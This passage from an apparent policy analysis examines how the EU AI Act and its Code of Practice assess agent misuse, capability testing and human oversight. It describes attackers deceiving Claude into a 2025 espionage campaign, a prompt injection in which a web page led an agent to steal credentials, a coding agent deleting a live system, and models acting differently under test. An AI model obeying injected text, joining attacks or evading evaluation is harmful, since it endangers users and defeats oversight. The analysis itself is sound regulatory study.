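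Under the Code, a developer that has signed must assess its systemic-risk model for cyber offence, whether the agent running on it is sold for programming or hiring. The developer must take into account the tools planned for the model and those it knows people use with similar models. If a separate company sells the agent, that company has no duties under the Code, so the developer has to anticipate which tools the company will connect and what it will let the agent do without permission.

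### The seven conditions under Article 9 and the Code

In the table, "required" means that a covered provider must consider the condition in its assessment. "Optional" means that the rules let the provider decide whether to consider it. Under Article 9, that decision usually depends on whether the provider accepts that a criminal attack is reasonably foreseeable.

| Condition | Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (systemic-risk models) |
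|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Optional: relevant if the provider treats an attack as foreseeable misuse | Required: every signatory must assess cyber offence |
| Tool access | Optional: a design choice, relevant on the same terms | Required: tests must reflect the tools in expected use |
| Access by harmful users | Optional: the Article mentions deployers' training and experience, but not their motives | Optional: potential sources include release strategy and the number and motivation of malicious actors |
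| Safeguards that can be got round | Optional: relevant if the provider relies on them against foreseeable misuse | Required: signatories must test the safeguards on which they rely |
| Cheap scale | Optional: affects how severe misuse could become | Optional: scalability is a potential source, but the list does not mention price |
| Late detection | Optional: the provider must review data gathered after release, but need not measure how quickly it would notice an attack | Absent from the list of sources |
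| Exposed targets | Absent: the provider cannot repair a stranger's network through design | Optional: potential sources include the vulnerability of the affected environment |

Article 9 does not guarantee that a provider will examine any of the seven conditions. The Code guarantees that a signatory will examine three of them, and a signatory that works through Appendix 1.3 carefully will come across three more.

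The most surprising omission from the list of sources is that the developer or the victim may be slow to detect an attack. Slow detection gave the extortionist of 2025 time to reach more victims. The Code requires monitoring after release, but only to show whether the model's risks are still acceptable, and it suggests filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. The list is open-ended, so a company could add slow detection to its own scenarios, but no item on the list would lead it to do so.

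Some conditions also appear in a narrower form than the recorded cases suggest. "Adversarial removal of guardrails" describes retraining an open model so that it no longer refuses, but it fits the spies' deception of Claude less naturally, because they left the guardrails in place.

### Malicious uses that the Act leaves to other laws

In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, examines the Act more broadly and judges how well it covers each of nine kinds of malicious use.

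Elcano found relatively extensive coverage only of state surveillance and oppression, mainly because the Act bans practices such as social scoring. It found partial or indirect coverage of disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyber offence. It found no direct coverage of biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons, concentration of power, or "intentional rogue AIs", meaning autonomous systems that someone deliberately releases with destructive goals.

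Cyber offence and intentional rogue AIs are the closest to autonomous misuse. Elcano found that the Act concentrates on protecting AI systems from attackers and leaves attacks carried out with AI largely outside its scope. For rogue AIs, Elcano found only the general duties on systemic-risk models, though human oversight of high-risk systems might help somewhat.

These ratings cover only the Act. They would be better if they included the Code, which requires assessments to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. The rating for abusive content is also out of date, because Elcano wrote before the Digital Omnibus added a ban on systems with inadequate safeguards against abusive sexual images.

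Elcano attributes many of the gaps to deliberate choices. Hacking, fraud and the use of biological weapons were already crimes, and legislators did not want to regulate the same conduct twice. Other EU laws cover some of the gaps, including the Cyber Resilience Act for cyber protection and the Digital Services Act for online persuasion. The Act excludes defence because member states are responsible for it. It exempts personal use because enforcing rules against individuals would require mass surveillance.

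Avoiding duplication is a good reason not to create a second crime of hacking, but a weaker reason to demand little of the companies whose products hackers use. Criminal law punishes attackers if the police can find and arrest them, but it does not require an AI company to check beforehand whether its agent would help them. Elcano itself argues that prosecution is a weak deterrent when AI makes crime easier and more tempting.

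Elcano also criticises the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as open to so many interpretations that enforcement will be inconsistent. It expects some companies to take advantage of this, and cites OpenAI's argument in court that the company was not responsible for a person's use of ChatGPT for self-harm because this was misuse or unforeseeable use of the product.

### Can a provider foresee what people will do with an agent?

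Some critics think the problem goes beyond vague wording. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that the Act's whole method fails when providers apply it to general agents. Faroldi directs a research centre on AI and reasoning at the University of Pavia and took part in a working group on the Code.

Conventional risk assessment, in this account, needs a stable intended purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity an assessor can estimate. A coffee machine meets these conditions because an engineer can list the few ways people might misuse it. A coding agent can combine actions in sequences its developer never considered, and can discover new ones itself. It also changes its surroundings as it works, for example by sending an email or altering a file, so the likely harm depends partly on what it has already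 done. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to guide an assessment, while a more specific one would misdescribe a product people buy because it can do many different tasks.

Faroldi believes the Code has this problem too, and that more careful testing cannot solve it. The Code treats autonomy and long-term planning as sources of risk, but it still calls for providers to identify harms in advance. Many of its suggested safeguards check individual inputs and outputs, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

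Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's procedure can address the misuse of agents in principle, but doubt that even a careful review will reliably show how someone might steer an agent towards harm. People who misuse agents try to avoid notice, and some risks arise only when a particular agent meets particular tools and surroundings. They conclude that nobody can finish the assessment before release and that companies must keep revising it while the agent is in use.

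Defenders of the Act's method can reply that product safety law has never demanded a complete list of misuses. Machinery manufacturers have long had to consider foreseeable misuse without predicting every accident. Much like the standard of care in negligence law, "reasonably foreseeable" refers to what a competent provider with current knowledge ought to expect. The drafting history supports this view, since the Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to identify "foreseeable" risks and legislators later added "reasonably".

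On this view, two further principles deal with the remaining uncertainty. Under proportionality, a provider must take more precautions where the possible harm is greater, and may stop when the burden of further safeguards would far outweigh their benefit. Under the "state of the art" principle, the standard rises as knowledge improves, so a risk nobody could reduce in 2024 may be unacceptable in 2027. A provider that finds an unexpected danger after release must include it in the next round of risk assessment.

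Much of this disagreement depends on how precisely a provider has to describe a misuse. Faroldi is right that no one could list every sequence of commands an agent might run. No developer could have predicted that Claude would single out one server at a Mexican water utility. But a developer could predict that an agent with scanning tools and a network to explore would find valuable servers, and that some customers would lie about having permission. The seven conditions are this general, so a provider can examine each one without knowing the details of a future attack.

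The reply also has a weakness, because proportionality helps a provider decide how much to do about a danger only after somebody has noticed it. The state of the art helps with noticing only if it requires a thorough search, and the two sets of rules differ on this. Article 8 of the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art for high-risk systems, so a provider might defend a narrow assessment by showing that its competitors' were equally narrow. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept, so a signatory cannot justify poor scenarios by showing that everybody else's are poor.

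Faroldi would keep a form of conventional assessment for agents in closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment. There, a provider could estimate how often the agent breaks specified rules. For general agents, Faroldi proposes systems that understand legal rules and treat them as reasons for acting. This might help when a user openly asks for help with a crime, but it would have been less useful against the spies who persuaded Claude in 2025 that it was doing lawful security work.

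## Capability testing and how well it predicts misuse

After a company writes a misuse scenario, it has to find out whether its model has the capabilities the scenario requires. The Code of Practice relies heavily on capability testing because signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do. Article 9 gives it a smaller role because it ties the required tests to a system's intended purpose.

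### From a scenario to a release decision

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show how a company arrives at a claim about capability. Anthropic released both models in May 2025 and described the tests in a system card, a public document on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

Capability testing starts with a threat scenario. In one Anthropic scenario, unskilled criminals use a model to launch far more small attacks than they could manage alone. Anthropic estimated that recovering from an average attack costs a large company millions or tens of millions of dollars, and it thought the criminals' main obstacle was automating the attacks.

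Testers cannot have a model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Anthropic mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. It developed some with outside experts and took others from Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. For a more realistic test, it used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each, developed with Carnegie Mellon University.

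The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic gave its models a code editor, a command line and standard hacking programs, and counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. On the simulated networks, it added a harness, which is software that helps a model plan and carry out a long series of steps. Experts had built their knowledge of attacks into the harness.

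The attempts produce a score, which the developer compares with a risk tier. Under the Code, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

Finally, the signatory adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that testers missed, improvements after the assessment, and people getting round the safeguards. For example, if a company's tier begins where a model takes over a simulated network in half of its attempts, the company might act once the model succeeds in 30 percent. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be. If the risk is still unacceptable, the signatory must hold back or restrict the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

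An error early in this procedure carries through to the end, so even a precise score on a poorly chosen task measures the wrong thing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It describes standardised capability tests as difficult to develop because benchmarks cannot capture the complexity of the real world. It also says that better measurement should reduce the need for large safety margins, which implies that companies need them for now.

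### How hard the testers have to try

A model can do badly on a test because the testers used it badly. When Anthropic tested its models on a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating, but suspected that part of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly to the older model. All three scores were well below 0.6, the threshold at which Anthropic would have looked more closely, so the problem probably did not affect the release, though it could have if the threshold had been 0.4.

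Appendix 3.2 of the Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of tests failing to bring out a model's full capabilities (under-elicitation), for instance by giving the model more computing time, better tools or further training. At a minimum, signatories must be as good at drawing out these capabilities as the misusers in their scenarios. They must also match the software and tools that people are likely to use with the model.

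Matching the misusers is therefore a minimum requirement. A signatory whose scenario involves only unskilled criminals still has to use state-of-the-art techniques, so a few simple prompts should not be enough. But the choice of misuser still affects what software the testers build and how long they keep trying. To match the spies of 2025, testers would have needed to run several instances of Claude together for days, with a shared record of progress. According to Anthropic, the spies connected Claude to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that a competent testing team could also have used.

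Misusers can also become more capable suddenly. A company that in spring 2026 had designed its tests around the abilities of unskilled criminals would have had to run them again after the release of ARTEX, which came with ready-made coordination.

Under Appendix 3, test teams should also normally have at least 20 business days for each evaluation. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Anthropic watched for refusals in its cyber tests and found no sign that they had lowered the scores. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and the Code requires testers to minimise this risk.

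Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, who may try approaches the company's staff did not consider. The US and British government AI safety and security institutes tested Opus 4 before its release. A signatory that searches early and finds no qualified evaluators can proceed without them, but it must then treat its own results as less certain.

### Models that count as "similarly safe"

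Companies release new models every few months, and repeating every test for a minor update would take time that testers could spend on a more dangerous model. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The signatory still assesses the new model, but does not have to use outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report.

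To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model's scores on quick benchmarks of general ability and the specific risk must be no higher than the older reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. And the signatory must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model more dangerous.

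The route is only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the Code's full process or was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. Opus 4 meets the date condition, even though Anthropic had set no formal threshold for its cyber capabilities. The signatory must also have no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and evidence of serious misuse could disqualify the model. If that happens, the signatory has up to six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped, which is longer than it took for thousands of ARTEX control panels to appear on the internet.

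Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model, noting that it was not more capable than the company's most advanced models and was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. This comparison is informative if the stronger model's safeguards are adequate and the weaker model's are equally good. It doesn't establish that the weaker model is harmless, since attackers accomplished a great deal with mid-range models in 2026.

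### What a failed test can rule out

A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability at the tested task, provided the model did not already know the answer from its training data. A model that fails with certain prompts, tools and a limited number of attempts might succeed when someone uses a better harness. An attack that succeeds in a test may still fail on a real network, where defenders could stop it.

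Simple arithmetic shows how little a series of failures can rule out. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with 50 failures at 95 percent confidence:

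*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true rate may be zero, but it could also be as high as 5.8 percent. At 5.8 percent, the probability that 50 attempts all fail is 0.05. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 99.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials.

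| Failed trials, with no success | Highest compatible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Anthropic's 30 attempts correspond to the first row. If Opus 4 failed a challenge every time, the results could not exclude a success rate of almost one in ten. To show that the risk of any success in 100 attempts is no more than 5 percent, testers would need about 5,840 consecutive failures. If each trial took an hour, running them one after another would take eight months, although testers can run many copies of a model at once.

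Assuming that attempts are independent can misstate an attacker's chance of success. If 5.8 percent of companies have a weakness the model can exploit every time and the rest have none, an attacker who tries one company 100 times has a 5.8 percent chance of success, because each attempt repeats the first result. An attacker who tries 100 different companies is almost certain to break into at least one, even though the average success rate per attempt is the same.

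Attackers also learn from their failures by rewording a prompt, changing a tool or abandoning a method, so their later attempts may succeed more often than their first. But repeated failures on a real network may alert its owner, or lead the AI company to close the attackers' account before they make a hundred attempts. A tester who runs the same prompt 50 times on the same challenge measures neither effect.

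Scoring a whole challenge as pass or fail can hide progress too. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each one. It will finish the whole attack about 11 percent of the time. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, that rises to 66 percent, even though the model is no better. The spies reviewed Claude's work at several points, so they did not need a model that could complete an intrusion without a mistake.

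Test results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an assessor of a coding agent might state that the results assume no public software can coordinate several copies of the agent in an attack. The release of ARTEX would then have invalidated the assessment immediately.

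### Predictions before the 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 allows an imperfect comparison between a developer's tests and later misuse. Anthropic's account names Claude Code but not the model running inside it. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, also refers to Claude Code. The model was most likely one of those Anthropic was selling when it detected the campaign in mid-September, namely Sonnet 4, Opus 4 or an update called Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran cyber evaluations on Opus 4.1 too, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

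Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports these results on challenges involving web applications, encryption, insecure software, the analysis of compiled programs, and networks. The times are rough estimates for one person.

| Difficulty | Opus 4 solved | Sonnet 4 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 1.5 hours) | 23 of 29 | 21 of 29 |
| Medium (1.5 to 4 hours) | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard (well over 4 hours) | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

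Anthropic considered the network challenges to be the closest to a real operation. Opus 4 solved two of the four and Sonnet 4 solved one, the first time a Claude model had solved any without a harness. Anthropic concluded that the models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", but expected future models to improve.

Anthropic had nevertheless described something like the coming campaign. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the third level, ASL-3, elite attackers would use a model to run many operations in parallel, possibly with a harness built by experts. The spies did much the same a few months later, with a harness of their own. Another scenario, a rise in small attacks by unskilled criminals, resembles what the British and American authorities reported in autumn 2026.

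Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any level, so no test score would automatically have required more safeguards or a delay. Anthropic wrote instead that the subject needed "ongoing assessment." The Code would now require a threshold, although a company worried only about catastrophe could set it well above the capabilities the spies needed.

The tests on simulated networks were the most relevant but produced the least information. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three networks, but gave no scores, and it did not test Sonnet 4 on them. A company might reasonably concentrate on its strongest model, but an attacker who wants to run many copies may prefer Sonnet 4 because it is cheaper.

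The tests also did not measure how much of a human team's work a model could take over. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave a preliminary estimate at a December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He testified that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. The campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, so a test for new techniques alone would have missed what the spies gained.

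Anthropic could defend its conclusion as stated, because the spies broke into only a handful of organisations, nobody has reported a catastrophe, and the company had never claimed that its models were useless to hackers. But anyone who used the conclusion to judge whether criminals or spies could benefit from the models would have been misled. A better test for that purpose would have compared how many simulated companies one operator could attack in a week with and without Claude. The Code lists such comparisons, known as human uplift studies, among its suggested methods but does not require them.

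### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of its findings before release, and offered it only to trusted cyber defenders. These users need help with tasks that look like attacks, so Anthropic did not let its classifiers (automatic filters that detect dangerous requests) block their exchanges. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber part of the model's system card, adds that Anthropic planned stricter controls for general releases of future models with strong cyber capabilities, which would block prohibited uses and most high-risk requests that could serve either attack or defence.

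Scores on Cybench, a public benchmark, cannot explain this decision. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, with a 100 percent success rate on single attempts. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released generally, had the same score. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4 had solved only 22 of 39 challenges with up to 30 attempts at each. When two models solve every challenge, the benchmark cannot show which is more dangerous, so Anthropic must have relied on harder tests or on expert judgement.

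This exposes a weakness in the Code's lighter route. If a signatory used Cybench as its quick cyber benchmark, Mythos Preview would look no more dangerous than Opus 4.6. The other conditions should prevent that mistake, because the signatory must also compare the models' general ability and consider any other known differences. Its benchmarks must be state of the art, and one that every new model passes is unlikely to qualify. Still, a company that wants to avoid outside evaluators has a reason to keep using an old benchmark.

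None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved a Mythos-class model, so the restriction seems to have kept the model away from the attackers Anthropic caught. Withholding the strongest model denied them any extra ability it had but left them with the abilities they already had.

The law's contribution is hard to judge. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duties, and the company already had its own policy of testing models before release. The case shows that a developer can find a dangerous capability in time and give up general sales because of it, but a less cautious developer might not do the same.

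### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, developers had more reason to fear that their models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, which it says was also the level for the previous Sonnet model, but put Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, and it called the step precautionary.

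The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as saying that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in some parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. But both new models made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from that summer on how much models of this generation could help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and their competitors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

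Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

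The results were far below expectations. The table compares the completion rates for the three central tasks with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with predictions from subject experts and forecasters with strong track records.

| | Internet only | AI models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

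The group with AI models was 0.79 times as likely to finish as the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, so the interval is wide enough to include a large reduction, no effect, and the roughly twofold increase that the forecasters expected. At the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

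Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

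Part of the difficulty was getting the models to give good answers. Participants got useful instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. A beginner may not recognise such an error or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. All participants had four hours of training in using AI. A team with more practice, or with some knowledge of biology, might have got much more out of the same models.

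The trial does not prove that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions. Anthropic had to decide in May, before the trial began, and could not rule out a serious risk. It also had to consider people more skilled than the participants. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that defeated many participants. However, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real beginner would have faced further obstacles.

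Test scores can overstate or understate the risk of misuse, and the comparison with cyberattacks suggests why. In the laboratory, a person had to understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand, so strong results on written biology tests overstated how much beginners would gain. In the espionage campaign, Claude ran the commands itself and the operators were experienced, so Anthropic's modest scores on difficult challenges did little to predict how much labour the spies would save.

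## Human oversight when the user is the attacker

Tests before release can underestimate what a model will do for a skilled attacker, so monitoring after release also matters. The AI Act's main provision for this is human oversight of high-risk systems. Most general agents fall outside that category, but the provision is the Act's fullest description of how people should control a running system, and agent developers have voluntarily built similar controls.

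### What providers build and what deployers do

The European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider build oversight controls into the product, specify controls for the deployer to set up, or do both. The controls must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
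- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

For an agent that screens job applicants, this might mean showing the reasons for each ranking, warning against accepting rankings automatically, and providing a way to stop the agent before it sends rejection letters.

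Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers and to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues find that although the provider must specify oversight measures, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. A deployer that appoints a trained employee, observes the system and suspends it when a risk appears may have done enough. A stricter reading is possible, because the European Commission's version of Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and refers to "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider".

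Laux and Ruschemeier describe a similar asymmetry in who is responsible for automation bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the people who might rely too heavily on the system usually work for the deployer.

### Overseers who want the attack to succeed

Under Article 14, oversight should reduce risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. But the deployer chooses the overseer, and a criminal group will choose one of its own members. The abilities that the article lists for overseers would then help the attack, because an operator who understands a model's limits knows which results to check, and one who can override it can correct its mistakes.

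The spies who used Claude in 2025 oversaw it fairly well if judged only by the abilities listed in Article 14, since they checked its findings and approved each major step.

Some attackers may not have a deployer's duties, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. A lone activist might claim this exemption, though a court could well refuse to treat attacks on political parties as purely personal. The exemption matters little in practice, because a person prepared to commit serious computer crimes is unlikely to comply with the Act's human oversight requirement.

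Oversight can do more when the user and the overseer are different people. If an employee turns an honest company's agent against a competitor, a manager who sees the commands can stop the attack. The Act has one somewhat similar rule, for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a corrupt employee would need to deceive or recruit a colleague. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. The Act has no equivalent for agents that run commands on computer networks.

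The oversight duty fits hijacking better, because the user wants to stop the attack. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an attacker who hid instructions in a web page. An agent browsing for a user followed the instructions, stole the user's login credentials and sent them to an outside server. A user who had to approve each action might have refused the upload, but a stop button would have been useless once the credentials were sent.

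This is one reason Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act for treating a halt as straightforward. They also cite Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping an agent does not restore what it has deleted. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if somebody can specify beforehand which events should trigger it, and that reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The overseer therefore has to recognise the danger of an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

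### How well people oversee machines

The main critique of human oversight predates the AI Act's adoption. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them.

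Human overseers erred both by trusting algorithms too much and by overriding them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explaining an algorithm's output could increase trust in wrong answers. Some evidence was more favorable, including an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors.

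Green also concluded from this evidence that a policy relying on ineffective oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt, and shifts blame for failures from the officials who chose the system to the junior staff who operate it. Green proposed that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to produce evidence that their planned oversight works and submit that evidence for public review. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require testing whether real overseers do so.

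The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, later ran such a trial. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on the trial, for which the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another received recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the biased one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

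The warning made no measurable difference to how closely people followed the advice. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those with the discriminatory system favoured men, while those with the fair system showed no gender bias. When the system gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always accepting its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, even though the recommendations did shift people's choices.

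In interviews for the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The paper concludes from this that organisations need a system of checks and should not depend on individual overseers.

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. In some rounds, a simulated AI gave them racially biased suggestions, and their choices came to resemble those suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

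These experiments concern judgements about people, where the right answer is often debatable. Reviewing an agent's commands is easier in one respect, because deleting a database that the company wants to keep is plainly wrong.

### Approval habits among users of coding agents

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they think harder about occasional large decisions than about frequent small ones. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe.

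More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

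The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software blogger Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that people tire of confirming actions. But Willison wants more independent evidence for the company's safety claims and notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through.

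Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off these requests, either entirely or for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 to around 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could work well when an agent spends ten minutes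 on the wrong approach, but it offers less protection against a hijacked agent, which can send out a password with a single command.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. A major developer has therefore largely stopped relying on users to approve each action, the control closest to Article 14's power to intervene.

### The time it takes to review an agent's work

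One person would not have time to review every action of a busy AI agent. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the review takes 8.3 hours, a full working day with no breaks and no time to investigate anything suspicious. An agent taking one action per second would need 30 people reviewing at the same time, and the spies' requests in 2025 peaked at several per second.

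Defenders of human oversight reply that people don't need to review every action. The table shows some alternatives for the same 1,000 actions. The share of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's analysis of almost a million actions by its customers' agents. The figure of one tenth for sensitive actions follows one company's practice, described below.

| What a person reviews | Actions | Time for each | Total |
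|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| The most sensitive 10% | 100 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| A random 5% | 50 | 30 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Irreversible actions (0.8%) | 8 | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |

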